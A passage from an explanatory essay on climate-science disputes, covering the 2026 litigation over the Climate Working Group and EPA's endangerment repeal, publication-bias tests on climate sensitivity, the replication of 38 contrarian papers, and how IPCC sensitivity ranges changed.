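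On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the violations were "established as a matter of law". According to the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he considered the harm remedied because the government had by then handed over the group's records, and he dismissed EPA from the case. The Department of Energy said it was pleased that he hadn't barred it from using the report. His ruling concerned how the group worked, and working in secret doesn't make the group's claims about hurricanes wrong.

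EPA repealed the endangerment finding two weeks later. Its proposal had relied heavily on the Climate Working Group, but the agency wrote in a footnote to *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) that, partly because of commenters' concerns, it was not relying on the group's report "for any aspect of this final action". It also dropped its proposal to make a new scientific finding and instead argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, that Congress never clearly gave the agency power over so large a question, and that limits on vehicle emissions would be futile. EPA added that it still had concerns about the science behind the 2009 finding and was not endorsing it.

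EPA decided that it didn't need to settle the scientific questions, so it is a mistake to cite the repeal as proof that the government found climate science inadequate or as an official rejection of the group's conclusions.

Opponents began challenging the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February. Environmental and health groups filed a further suit in June over EPA's procedures, according to Chemnick (2026) in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*. On 29 July about 20 states, several large cities and environmental groups asked the court to pause the main case for 30 days. Menton (2026) quotes their motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, a blog post supporting the repeal. The challengers say EPA first based its futility argument on the group's draft, then replaced it in the final rule with a new analysis whose data and methods it had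 never disclosed for comment. Menton calls this reason for delay trivial. By mid-August 2026 the court had set no timetable for arguments on whether the repeal is lawful, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), also from a blog hostile to climate regulation. In September, Earthjustice's *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026) reported that EPA was moving on to the rules for power plants.

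### Do defenders of a consensus select too?

Defenders of a consensus pick studies too, and the same test applies to five supporting papers as to five contrary ones. Suppose the consensus on the cause of warming were wrong, but nearly everyone in the field believed it. A defender could still find five papers that endorsed it, or five thousand, so sending five to a doubter proves nothing.

Assessments select studies on a much larger scale. Weatherall and colleagues point out that people who write literature reviews choose the studies that seem most relevant and important, and that it is hard to see how they could do so without relying on what they already believe. An honest reviewer can therefore produce a biased sample without noticing. The Climate Working Group's complaint that assessors play down inconvenient findings could be true, and a reader shouldn't dismiss it merely because of who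 made it.

One protection is a search rule fixed in advance. Reviewers of medical trials commonly state which databases and search terms they will use and which studies will qualify, then list what they excluded and why. Another team can repeat the search and see whether anything is missing. Readers also learn how many papers the reviewers looked through, which they don't know when an advocate presents five. The rule has to suit the question. For example, the keyword search by Lynas and colleagues was good for finding sceptical papers, but they needed a random sample to show how common such papers are. No search rule can recover studies that nobody published, and reviewers still have to judge how much weight each study deserves.

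IPCC authors mostly rely on their knowledge of the field instead of a single search rule, which gives them more freedom to choose which studies to include. Open review makes up for some of this. The 2021 physical-science volume had 1,891 reviewers. If each had a one in a thousand chance of noticing that a particular paper was missing and saying so, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 85%. A contrary paper's own author has a strong reason to point out the omission. Reviewers can't force the IPCC's authors to change their minds, but the authors have to reply, and anyone can read the exchange afterwards.

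Federal employees gave the Climate Working Group's draft a much smaller review, and their names came out only because the judge ordered it. One could defend the group as an advocate for the case that the assessors had neglected. Yudkowsky thinks two biased advocates can be almost as good as one curious investigator when a question has just two sides, because each has a motive to produce what the other leaves out. But this works only if the decision-maker hears both before deciding. EPA published its proposal on the day the public first saw the group's report, so the critics' answers could affect only the final rule, and by then the agency had stopped relying on the report.

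## Is the climate literature distorted, and do contrary climate papers survive checking?

Publication bias could favour either side of a dispute about climate, so researchers have looked for it in the published results. They usually start with a funnel plot, a graph with each study's estimate on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Precise studies should cluster near the true value at the top, and imprecise ones should scatter to both sides lower down, forming an upside-down funnel. Suppose the true value is 3. Studies with a standard error of 0.2 will mostly fall between 2.6 and 3.4, and those with a standard error of 1.5 will mostly fall between 0 and 6. If journals reject low estimates, the bottom left of the funnel will be empty, and the remaining imprecise studies will average well above 3.

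A regression puts a number on the lopsidedness:

estimate = c + b × standard error + chance error.

Without selection, b should be about zero, because an imprecise study is as likely to be too low as too high. A positive b means less precise studies report higher values. The constant c is the value the line predicts for a perfectly precise study, and researchers often treat it as the literature's estimate corrected for bias. If the true effect is zero and journals print only significant positive results, every published estimate will be at least about twice its standard error, and b will be about 2.

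But an empty corner can have other causes. Small trials of a drug may recruit sicker patients, who benefit more. Two methods may differ in both their answers and their precision. For some quantities, the formula ties the estimate to its standard error, so high estimates come with large standard errors even when every study is published.

### Do published estimates of climate sensitivity run too high?

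Reckova and Irsova (2015), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Anthropogenic Climate Change*, applied these tools to 48 estimates of climate sensitivity from 16 papers published between 2001 and 2013. The estimates ranged from 0.7°C to 10.4°C, with a mean of 3.27°C, and the left side of the funnel was almost empty. In the simplest regression, b was 1.8 and c was 1.7°C, so the line predicts an estimate of about 3.5°C from a study with a standard error of 1°C, but only 1.7°C from one with a standard error of zero.

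Other versions of the regression also gave a large b, and Reckova and Irsova concluded that selection in this literature was severe. Most of their corrected values for climate sensitivity fell between 1.4°C and 2.3°C. Their preferred figure was 1.6°C, about half the uncorrected mean, with a 95% interval of 1.2°C to 2.0°C. Warming of 1.6°C would still be substantial, but the interval lies almost entirely below the IPCC's very likely range of 2°C to 5°C.

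They also suggested that almost half of all estimates might be unpublished. Of the 48 estimates, 5 were at or below their average corrected value of about 1.7°C and 43 were above it. If the true value were 1.7°C and estimates fell evenly on either side, there should be another 38 low ones. This count isn't separate evidence of selection, because it assumes the corrected value is right. If the true value were 3°C, far fewer would be missing.

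### Can the pattern appear without selection?

Many estimates of climate sensitivity come from comparing how much the world has warmed with how strongly outside influences have heated it. In the simplest version,

S = F₂ₓ × ΔT ÷ (ΔF − ΔN).

S is climate sensitivity, and F₂ₓ is the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. ΔT is the warming between an early period and a recent one. ΔF is the change in heating over the same time from greenhouse gases, aerosol pollution, the sun and other outside influences. ΔN is the change in the rate at which the planet, mostly the ocean, stores heat. The denominator is therefore the part of the added heating that warming has so far offset.

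This example applies the formula to invented numbers and does not reanalyze the 48 estimates. Suppose F₂ₓ is 3.75, ΔT is 0.8°C, ΔF is 2.0 and ΔN is 0.5. The true sensitivity is then 3.0 ÷ 1.5 = 2.0°C. Scientists know the warming much better than the cooling effect of aerosols, so suppose every study measures the denominator with a standard error of 0.4 and everything else exactly. The table shows five such studies, with denominators ranging from two standard errors too high to two too low. Reckova and Irsova calculated each standard error from the lower end of the study's range, and the last column is based on a similar method.

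| Measured ΔF − ΔN | Estimate of S | Estimate with the denominator one standard error higher | Standard error of S, lower side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.30°C | 1.11°C | 0.19°C |
| 1.9 | 1.58°C | 1.30°C | 0.27°C |
| 1.5 | 2.00°C | 1.58°C | 0.42°C |
| 1.1 | 2.73°C | 2.00°C | 0.73°C |
| 0.7 | 4.29°C | 2.73°C | 1.56°C |

All five studies are equally good, and nobody has hidden any. But the higher the estimate, the larger its standard error, because dividing by a smaller number magnifies any error in that number. A line through the five rows has a b of about 2.1 and a c of about 1.0°C. Someone using the regression would wrongly diagnose severe publication bias and adjust the sensitivity to half its true value. (Weighting the rows by how often each would occur barely changes this.) The studies that look most precise are the ones that overestimated the denominator, so giving them more weight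 lowers the estimate.

The formula also explains why very low estimates are scarce. An estimate below 1°C requires a measured denominator above 3.0, which is 3.75 standard errors above the true value. That would happen in about one study in 11,000. An estimate above 3°C requires a measured denominator below 1.0, which would happen in about one study in nine. Reckova and Irsova expected chance to produce at least a few negative estimates and more low positive ones, but with this formula it would hardly ever produce either.

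Their data contain signs of this skew. Five of the 48 estimates had an infinite upper limit, which the formula gives when the range for the denominator includes zero, as in the last row of the table. Published means were also higher on average than published medians. Reckova and Irsova took their comparison of the two as a hint that researchers prefer to report high numbers, but the mean of a distribution with a long upper tail exceeds its median anyway.

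They checked for this by adding a measure of each estimate's lopsidedness to the regression. It wasn't significant, so they concluded that selection was the better explanation. But they had to leave out six estimates with an infinite or missing upper limit, which include the most lopsided ones. Lopsidedness and standard error are also about 98% correlated in the invented example, so if real estimates behave similarly, it would be hard to separate the two with a regression on 42 of them.

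A better check would invert the formula and use (ΔF − ΔN) ÷ ΔT, which measures how strongly the planet resists warming. The errors in this quantity are nearly symmetrical, and its standard error is 0.5 in every row of the table, so the false pattern disappears. If journals had rejected low estimates of sensitivity, a funnel plot of this quantity would still have a gap at the high values, which correspond to low sensitivities.

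The derivation means that a lopsided funnel is poor evidence of selection here, and that a reader shouldn't treat 1.6°C as a corrected estimate of climate sensitivity. The narrow interval around that figure is calculated on the assumption that selection made the funnel lopsided. The derivation doesn't rule out selection, and both causes may be at work. Not all the estimates come from this exact formula, though other methods that infer sensitivity from past warming tend to produce the same skew.

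### Do journals prefer alarming results?

In a 2008 study cited by Reckova and Irsova, Patrick Michaels sorted 116 articles on global warming from *Science* and *Nature* by whether they made the outlook better or worse, and found a bias towards "worse". His method, vote counting, ignores how large or well supported each result is. It also requires an assumption about what a fair count would look like. If earlier forecasts were unbiased, good and bad surprises should be about equally common, but if those forecasts were too mild, even an unbiased literature would report mostly bad news. Michaels may have found an editorial preference for alarming papers, a run of underestimates, or both. *Science* and *Nature* also compete for striking findings, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the field.

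A team of ecologists got a different answer from a broader sample. They describe their study in The Conversation as a test of whether climate researchers hide results that don't fit. They plotted 1,154 experimental results from 120 articles in 31 journals against sample size and found no gap where the non-significant results should be, even among small studies.

They did find that the most prominent results were the largest. The table gives average effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 2 means the experimental and control groups differed by twice the normal variation within a group. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations each of its recent papers receives in a year.

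| Journal's impact factor | Average effect in the main text | Average effect in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | 1.60 | 2.04 |
| Above 9 | 2.65 | 5.27 |

The high-impact journals also tended to publish studies with smaller samples, which makes exaggeration more likely. Someone who reads only the abstracts in leading journals will see effects about three times as large as those in the full text of papers elsewhere. If that reader then finds a contrary paper reporting a modest effect, the paper may contradict the abstracts without contradicting the evidence.

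The gap between abstracts and main text was widest in the two years after the IPCC's 2007 report, when abstracts averaged 2.82 and main texts 1.87. After someone stole and released climate scientists' emails in November 2009 (known as Climategate), the gap shrank to 2.14 against 1.72 and was no longer significant. Public scrutiny might have made authors more careful, but many other things changed in those years, and the researchers accept that their data can't identify the cause.

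Their sample can't support their conclusion in The Conversation that "there is no publication bias in climate change research". Every article was about how climate change affects marine life, for example whether acidified seawater weakens shells, so the sample can't show whether research on other topics, such as climate sensitivity, is biased. They also made every negative effect positive before the analysis so that opposite effects wouldn't cancel out. As a result, they could check for missing null results but not for whether the literature favors harmful or beneficial effects, which is what Michaels was counting.

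These studies bear at most on how much global warming to expect and how badly it affects living things. None of them tests whether people are causing it. Critics who say that journals suppress dissent about the cause need other evidence, and one place to look for it is in the contrary papers that journals did publish.

### What happened when researchers checked 38 contrary papers?

Rasmus Benestad of the Norwegian Meteorological Institute and six colleagues tried to reproduce the results of 38 contrary papers and find out why the papers disagreed with the mainstream. Posting on the blog RealClimate as rasmus (2015), Benestad explains in *Let's learn from mistakes* that they chose the most visible papers, many of which supported reports from the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that opposes mainstream climate science. The project began with a request for a formal rebuttal of one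 paper. According to RealClimate (2013), the papers came in clusters, many shared authors, and they did not look like random cases of poor work.

The team treated each paper's claim as a hypothesis and tried to refute it. They rebuilt the analysis from the published description, using the same data where they could, and then changed one thing at a time, such as restoring omitted data or feeding the method random numbers to see whether it still produced an effect. They published their data and programs so that anyone could repeat the checks, and posted a summary of the cases, *Replication of a number of contrarian climate change studies* (Benestad, 2014).

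The best-known case is a 2011 paper by Ole Humlum, Jan-Erik Solheim and Kjell Stordahl. They looked for regular cycles in the last 4,000 years of a temperature record from a Greenland ice core and added together the three strongest. The combined curve fitted those years well. They then extended it as a forecast and concluded that natural cycles explained much of the recent climate and would continue to shape it.

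The ice core record goes back much further than 4,000 years, so Benestad's team extended the same curve back through the rest of the current warm period, to the end of the last ice age. The curve soon stopped resembling the measured temperatures.

This is a standard test for overfitting, which happens when a model has enough adjustable numbers to match chance features of the data it was built on. Each cycle has a length, a height and a starting point, so three cycles give nine numbers to adjust, before counting any underlying trend. The cycles were also long. A cycle of more than 500 years repeats fewer than eight times in 4,000 years, and almost any wandering series will seem to contain a few such slow waves. A good fit within the 4,000 years is therefore only weak evidence that the cycles are real. To pass the test, the curve also had to match the data outside that period, and it did not.

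Humlum and his co-authors answered that the test was unfair. They said they had openly explained why they used only the last 4,000 years, and had claimed forecasting skill for only 10% to 25% of the record's length, or 400 to 1,000 years. They argued that nobody should therefore expect the curve to hold for another 6,000 years. They added that their forecast started in 1850 and correctly showed warming from 1900 to 2000.

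The reply has some merit, since a real cycle can fade, but it weakens the paper's own argument. Humlum and his co-authors had suggested the moon and the sun as possible causes, and those were at work 8,000 years ago too. If the cycles come and go for unknown reasons, there is little reason to rely on them to predict the next few centuries. Getting the direction of change right for the 20th century is also weak evidence, because a curve made of slow waves has to go either up or down over that period and had about an even chance of being right.

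Their paper was also less contrary than it is reputed to be, because it said that the eventual return to cooling would depend on how much warming greenhouse gases caused.

### Which mistakes kept coming back?

In *Here's what happens when you try to replicate climate contrarian papers*, Nuccitelli, a co-author of the replication study, identifies selective use of data, curve fitting and implausible physics as flaws in the contrarian papers. Several of the papers attributed cycles to the moon, the planets or the sun, but the cycles differed from paper to paper.

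Some contrary papers used methods that removed the long-term trend they were supposed to explain. In a 2013 paper, Humlum and colleagues compared changes in carbon dioxide over 12 months with changes in temperature, found that carbon dioxide followed temperature, and inferred that it couldn't be causing the warming. Suppose fossil fuels add 2 parts per million every year, and a warm El Niño year adds one more. The annual changes are then 2, 2, 3, 2 and 2. A correlation depends only on departures from the average, so the steady 2 has no effect on the result, which reflects only the extra 1 from El Niño. The method would show carbon dioxide following temperature even if people had caused the entire long-term rise. Humlum replied that the long-term change is the sum of the short-term ones, which is true, but that sum includes the steady 2 that the correlation leaves out.

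Other errors were statistical. A 2007 paper led by David Douglass argued that climate models disagreed with observed warming in the tropics, because the observations lay outside the error bars of the models' average. It should have compared the observations with the spread of individual model runs, because the real climate is like a single run, with its own natural ups and downs. Suppose 25 models predict an average trend of 0.20°C per decade, with a standard deviation of 0.05°C, and the observed trend is 0.14°C. The standard error of the average is 0.05 ÷ √25 = 0.01°C, so the observed trend is six standard errors below the average. But it is only 1.2 standard deviations below, which is unremarkable for a single run.

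Solheim, Stordahl and Humlum also linked the length of the sunspot cycle to temperatures on Svalbard in the Arctic. Benestad's team counted at least ten tests, covering two time lags for each season and the whole year, on no more than about a dozen sunspot cycles. With a Bonferroni correction, the best of the ten would need a p-value of 0.005 or less to count as significant. Solheim objected that the seasons weren't chosen at random and that 15 of 16 places in a follow-up study gave a significant annual result. But neighbouring weather stations warm and cool together, so those 15 results are equivalent to far fewer than 15 independent ones.

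Matthew Huber, who edited the journal that reviewed an earlier version, thought many of the papers shared a simpler flaw. Huber (2013), in *Interactive comment on “Agnotology”*, points out that a correlation between temperature and something other than carbon dioxide doesn't show that carbon dioxide has no effect. A runner may get faster as she buys more expensive shoes, but the cause may still be her training. He adds that most of the papers ignored the established physics, which should have guided the interpretation of their statistics.

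### What did the criticised authors say?

The 2013 version was called *Agnotology: learning from mistakes*. Agnotology is the study of how ignorance spreads. The journal, *Earth System Dynamics*, let anyone comment in public. In the post *Agnotology, Climastrology, and Replicability Examined in a New Study*, co-author dana1981 (2013) welcomed comments from several people whose papers the team had criticised.

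Ross McKitrick, the economist who later joined the Climate Working Group, was one of them. McKitrick (2013), in *Comment on “Agnotology”*, calls the paper "a bait-and-switch" that promised an essay on method and delivered shallow criticism of papers its authors disliked. He also defended a 2004 paper of his, which had found that local warming trends were related to economic indicators. That would suggest that towns and industry had contaminated the temperature record. Benestad's team said he hadn't properly tested this result on data kept out of the analysis, and he answered that he had. They replied that his two sets of data weren't independent. If one French weather station is in the analysis and another is held back, both have similar weather and the same national economic figures, so predicting the second from the first is easy.

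The team was right that this makes a test too lenient, but McKitrick had reason to feel that they had left out his side of the exchange. He pointed to a 2007 paper with 500 further tests and a 2010 paper that dealt with nearby stations resembling each other. In response to public review, the team cut its passage on the 2007 paper, calling it peripheral, and corrected a claim that Humlum's 2011 paper had invoked the giant planets, which it never mentioned.

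The most important objection, raised by Hanekamp (2013) in *Interactive comment on “Agnotology”*, was that the team had examined only one side. The team challenged him to find similar cases in mainstream work, and listed four mainstream errors that scientists had acknowledged and dealt with, including one in NASA's temperature record and one about Himalayan glaciers in an IPCC report. But errors that happen to come to light are a poor measure of how many a determined critic would find. One referee called overfitting "sadly common in science", and the team agreed that such problems probably reached beyond the sceptical literature.

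Huber rejected the paper. He praised the open code but thought the paper mostly showed how different choices lead to different results, which doesn't show that any one choice is a mistake. That is a fair description of some cases, and the reanalyses of social-science data also found that results depended on such choices. It fits other cases badly, since no reasonable choice makes a correlation of annual changes useful for studying a steady rise. Five journals turned the paper down before *Theoretical and Applied Climatology* published a revised version in 2015. McKitrick and Richard Tol, another economist the team had clashed with, had each refereed it for one of the earlier journals. Benestad thought this made McKitrick a gatekeeper. McKitrick replied that editors had sent him the paper because it criticised him, and that they had asked others too.

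### How much can 38 failures prove?

Katharine Hayhoe, one of the seven authors, wrote that every one of the 38 analyses had an error and that correcting it "brought their results into line with the scientific consensus". The World Economic Forum (2017) repeated this and described the 38 as the papers from the past decade that had denied human-caused warming. They were only a selection, and Benestad says the team stopped at 38 but could have gone on. Cook (2020), another of the authors, cited the work to support the statement that the published studies rejecting mainstream climate science contain fatal errors.

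The replications don't fully support these statements. Humlum's cycles fail on older data, so the paper no longer gives a reason to doubt the consensus, but that failure doesn't measure how much people have warmed the planet. Several of the other corrections also remove evidence against the consensus without adding any for it.

Finding some error in all 38 papers is also only limited evidence that contrary papers are unusually flawed. If determined critics could find an error in 97% of ordinary papers, they would have about a 31% chance of finding one in every paper in a set of 38. At 90%, the chance would be about 2%. Nobody knows the right figure, because the team checked no mainstream papers. Benestad's reasons were that mainstream papers couldn't help explain why the contrary ones differed and that errors were more likely among outliers. The second reason assumes part of what a comparison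 would test. The team also accepted the consensus before it started, and several members had spent years arguing with the authors whose papers they were checking.

More recently, Flack (2026) examined a large set of contrarian climate claims and found a fallacy in every one, most often ignoring relevant evidence, cherry-picking or oversimplifying. The claims came from public debate rather than research papers. This study also lacks a matching set of popular claims from the other side, so we can't tell how unusual these fallacies are.

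A reader can still use the replications one at a time, because whether Humlum's curve fails on older data doesn't depend on who ran the test or how many mainstream papers would also fail. If one of her five papers is among the 38, she can look up the objection and the author's reply. If it isn't, she can check whether it makes the same kind of mistake. The replications support the conclusion that many of the contrary papers with the most public influence had serious flaws, but they can't be used to estimate the chance that the next one does.

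### What would a fair test look like?

To find out whether contrary papers are worse than others, researchers would need to draw a random sample of contrary papers from a complete list, such as one built from the searches by Lynas and colleagues. They would then compare each with a mainstream paper of similar age, subject, data and methods. For example, they should compare a contrary paper that fits curves to temperature records with a mainstream paper that does the same, not with a laboratory measurement of how gases absorb heat.

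The checkers shouldn't know which paper is which. This is hard to arrange because experts will often recognise a famous claim, but someone could remove the names and conclusions and give the checkers only the data, the method and a neutral question. The checkers should choose their tests in advance, including which data to hold back, and grade how much each flaw matters, so that a coding slip that changes the third decimal place doesn't count as much as one that reverses the result. Each paper should have at least two checkers, ideally one from each side of the dispute, and its authors should be able to reply before anyone counts the results.

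The comparison would also have to be large. If 60% of contrary papers and 40% of mainstream ones had a flaw serious enough to overturn the main finding, a study with 38 of each would have about a 40% chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance, it would need nearly 100 of each. Lynas and colleagues' random sample suggests there were only about 120 sceptical papers from 2012 to 2020, so a study that size would have to check most of them.

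## Have contrary studies ever moved an IPCC estimate?

Some contrary papers hold up well enough under checking to change an assessment. In 2013 the IPCC lowered the lower bound of its likely range for climate sensitivity from 2°C to 1.5°C because several new studies had found that the planet might warm less than expected. In 2021 it raised the lower bound to 2.5°C.

| Assessment | Likely range | Best estimate | Statements about extreme values |
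|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2°C to 4.5°C | About 3°C | Very unlikely below 1.5°C |
| 2013 | 1.5°C to 4.5°C | None | Extremely unlikely below 1°C, very unlikely above 6°C |
| 2021 | 2.5°C to 4°C | 3°C | Very likely 2°C to 5°C, virtually certain above 1.5°C |

A panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney had proposed the 2013 range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C in 1979, and the IPCC's third assessment still used it in 2001. The IPCC (2007) raised the lower end to 2°C on the basis of "analysis of models together with constraints from observations". It called this significant progress on a problem that had lasted for over 30 years.

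When a draft of the next report leaked in 2013, sceptics treated the return to 1.5°C as proof that earlier estimates had been overblown, according to Scientific American's *IPCC Revises Climate Sensitivity*. The change was smaller than it looked, because in 2007 the IPCC had already allowed up to a 10% chance that sensitivity was below 1.5°C. A "likely" range can leave up to a third of the probability outside it. If half of that third lay below the new range, the chance rose to about 17%.

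### Why did the lower limit fall?

*Long-term Climate Change*, the chapter on this question in the IPCC's 2013 report, says the change "reflects the evidence from new studies of observed temperature change." These studies, often called energy-budget studies, infer sensitivity from past warming with the formula given earlier.

Alexander Otto of Oxford and 16 colleagues published one of the best-known contrary studies in May 2013. Their central estimate of climate sensitivity was 2.0°C using data for the 2000s and 1.9°C using data for 1970 to 2009. Nicholas Lewis, an independent British researcher and one of the 16, then worked with Judith Curry, who later joined the Climate Working Group. In *The implications for climate sensitivity of AR5 forcing and heat uptake estimates* (2014; in print 2015), they repeated the calculation with the IPCC's own new figures for heating and heat uptake, and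 they updated it in 2018. Lewis and Curry's two papers came too late to influence the 2013 report, but they became the main case for a low sensitivity.

| Study | Central estimate | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Otto and colleagues, 2000s | 2.0°C | 1.2°C to 3.9°C |
| Otto and colleagues, 1970–2009 | 1.9°C | 0.9°C to 5.0°C |
| Lewis and Curry, 2015 | 1.64°C | 1.05°C to 4.05°C |
| Lewis and Curry, 2018 | 1.50°C | 1.05°C to 2.45°C |
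| Lewis and Curry, 2018, gaps in temperature record filled | 1.66°C | 1.15°C to 2.7°C |

IPCC authors had good reasons to take this work seriously. The method is simple enough for anyone to check, and it doesn't depend on how sensitive a climate model is. Otto's co-authors included some of the best-known people in the field, such as Piers Forster, Gabi Hegerl and Reto Knutti, so the low numbers didn't come only from outsiders. Lewis was an expert reviewer of the 2013 report, whose chart of published estimates included one by Richard Lindzen, the MIT sceptic.

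Supporters of the low estimates sometimes overstated how independent those estimates were of models. The British writer Matt Ridley, reporting an estimate by Lewis of 1.6°C to 1.7°C, wrote that there was no longer any need to "rely heavily on unproven models". The IPCC pointed out that the studies still needed models to estimate how the climate responds to heating. It added that the uncertainty in ocean heat uptake was substantial, and that natural variability could make results from a short period misleading.

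The evidence also conflicted. According to the IPCC's *Technical Summary*, observed warming best fitted a sensitivity in the lower part of the range, while the climate models that matched the present climate very well had sensitivities in the upper part. The IPCC therefore lowered the bottom of the range, kept the top unchanged and declined to give a best estimate, citing "a lack of agreement" among studies and types of evidence. A compromise estimate of 2.5°C would have hidden a conflict that the IPCC couldn't yet explain.

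All these studies accepted the core claim about human-caused warming and disputed only the amount. Even at 1.64°C, doubling carbon dioxide would cause more warming than the world had experienced by 2013. But if that figure were right, future warming would be much slower than most models predicted, which would matter greatly for policy.

### Better data raised the estimates

One problem was that many of the studies used HadCRUT4, a temperature record that didn't estimate temperatures where there were no measurements, including in much of the fast-warming Arctic. Suppose a tenth of the planet has no thermometers and has warmed by 2°C, while the rest has warmed by 0.8°C. The true average is 0.92°C, but the record shows 0.8°C, so any sensitivity calculated from it will be about 13% too low. *Comments on the GWPF climate sensitivity report* raised this objection to a report that Lewis co-wrote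 for the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British think tank critical of climate policy. When Lewis and Curry tested this in 2018, filling the gaps raised their estimate by about 11%.

The IPCC lists three revisions to the data in its 2021 report that raised energy-budget estimates:

- Newer records showed more warming since the 19th century.
- The estimated heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide went up by 8%.
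- Aerosol pollution turned out to have cancelled more of the greenhouse heating than the previous report had assumed, so a weaker net push had produced the observed warming.

When the authors put the new figures into the same kind of calculation Otto's team had used, the central estimate was 2.5°C, with a range of 1.6°C to 4.8°C. So the new figures closed about half the gap between 2°C and 3°C before the authors changed the method.

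### The pattern effect

The fourth revision concerned the method. An energy-budget study measures how much extra heat the planet has sent back to space for each degree of warming, and assumes that this amount will stay the same. But the amount depends on which parts of the ocean have warmed, a dependence climate scientists call the pattern effect.

Warming in the western tropical Pacific helps the planet get rid of heat in two ways. Warm air rises high there, so when the sea warms, it heats the upper air across the tropics, and this air radiates more heat to space. The warm upper air also acts as a lid over the cooler eastern Pacific, trapping moisture near the surface so that more low cloud forms and reflects sunlight.

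Warming in the eastern Pacific has nearly the opposite effect. The heat stays near the surface, which weakens the lid and breaks up low clouds, so the ocean absorbs more sunlight.

Since 1870 the western Pacific has warmed considerably, while the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean around Antarctica have warmed little. Parts of the eastern Pacific have even cooled since 1980. Because of this pattern, the planet has lost an unusually large amount of heat for each degree of warming. As Armour (2017) explains, scientists expect the Southern Ocean to warm substantially over the coming centuries, which will reduce this heat loss. Climate sensitivity calculated from the warming so far will therefore usually be too low.

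The IPCC's figures show how large the correction could be. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.93 watts per square metre, so an estimate of 2.5°C implies that the planet loses an extra 3.93 ÷ 2.5 = 1.57 watts for each degree of warming. If that loss eventually falls by 0.5 watts, sensitivity becomes 3.93 ÷ 1.07, or about 3.7°C. The IPCC's full calculation, which includes the uncertainty in each number, gives 3.5°C. The correction has less effect on a low estimate, and would raise Lewis and Curry's 1.64°C only to about 2.1°C.

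Researchers can test the energy-budget method on a climate model, because they know the model's true sensitivity. Applied to simulated historical warming, the method gave 1.8°C for a model with a sensitivity of 5.0°C, and 4.1°C for another with a sensitivity of 5.5°C. These errors are large, but both models are probably more sensitive than the real planet, so the error in real estimates is likely to be smaller.

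The size of the correction is still very uncertain. When researchers ran atmospheric models with observed sea temperatures, heat loss fell by an average of 0.6 watts per degree between the historical period and the eventual response. When models simulated the ocean too, the fall was often close to 0.1, which would give a sensitivity of only 2.7°C. But most of those models fail to reproduce the observed pattern of ocean warming. Lewis and the climate scientist Thorsten Mauritsen found a smaller effect with a different record of sea temperatures. The IPCC cited their result as a reason the effect might be smaller than earlier work suggested, and settled on a range of 0 to 1 watts per degree.

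Better data did more to raise the lower limit than the pattern effect, which often gets the credit. From historical warming alone, the IPCC judged sensitivity very likely to be above 1.8°C and likely to be above 2.2°C, and it calculated both limits as if there were no pattern effect. The effect mattered mainly for the upper limit, because it meant that historical warming could no longer rule out a high sensitivity.

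### Combining the evidence

In 2013 IPCC authors had several kinds of evidence but no agreed way to combine them, so they relied on expert judgement. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) used Bayes' rule to combine three kinds of evidence: the physics of clouds and other processes that amplify or dampen warming, the historical record, and ancient climates. They found that a sensitivity below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three, and that the cooling during the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5°C. Their 66% range was 2.6°C to 3.9°C, and it stayed within 2.3°C to 4.5°C when they changed their more doubtful assumptions.

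Combining different kinds of evidence can narrow a range even when each kind is weak, because the likelihood ratios of independent kinds multiply. The gain is smaller here because the three kinds partly share assumptions.

The IPCC's 2021 assessment took a similar approach and added "emergent constraints", which use relationships, across many models, between climate sensitivity and something scientists can observe.

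| Evidence | Central estimate | Very likely range or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Physical processes | 3.4°C | 2.1°C to 7.7°C |
| Historical warming | 2.5°C to 3.5°C | Above 1.8°C |
| Ancient climates | 3.3°C to 3.4°C | Above 1.5°C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4°C to 3.3°C | 1.5°C to 5°C |
| All four combined | 3°C | 2°C to 5°C |

The IPCC justified the narrower range by citing "a high level of agreement among the different lines of evidence". It chose 2°C and 5°C as the ends of the very likely range, then placed the ends of the likely range about halfway between those and the best estimate, at 2.5°C and 4°C. It rounded to the nearest half degree, so the difference between 2.5°C and, say, 2.3°C means little.

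They also stopped counting the sensitivities of climate models as direct evidence, partly because models share code and may share errors. Critics who distrusted the models had wanted a change like this, though models still contributed indirectly to all four kinds of evidence.

### Lewis's objection

Lewis challenged Sherwood and colleagues in a 2022 paper, *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence*. He argued that they had made mistakes in calculating their likelihoods, and that their choice of prior could produce misleading ranges. He instead used a prior derived mathematically from the structure of the problem, and replaced some of their inputs with values he considered more recent or better justified. His central estimate was 2.16°C, with a 66% range of 1.75°C to 2.7°C and a 90% range of 1.55°C to 3.2°C. He concluded that values between 1.5°C and 2°C were quite plausible.

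The statistical criticism deserves an answer on its merits, but most of the drop came from the new inputs. Lewis and Sherwood's team both had a lot of freedom in choosing values for cloud behaviour, aerosol cooling, ice-age temperatures and the pattern effect, and several defensible choices in the same direction can move the result a long way. Sherwood and colleagues could reply that they tried a range of alternative assumptions one at a time, and none brought the bottom of their 66% range below 2.3°C. Lewis could answer that changing one input at a time won't show the full effect if several are wrong in the same direction.

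Comparing credentials can't settle this dispute. A reader without the expertise to judge each input should give Lewis's estimate some weight but not replace the IPCC's with it. The two estimates are also closer than the dispute suggests. Lewis's central estimate, which combines several kinds of evidence, lies inside the IPCC's very likely range and is about half a degree higher than the estimates he and Curry made from historical warming alone.

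### Could sensitivity be higher than the IPCC thinks?

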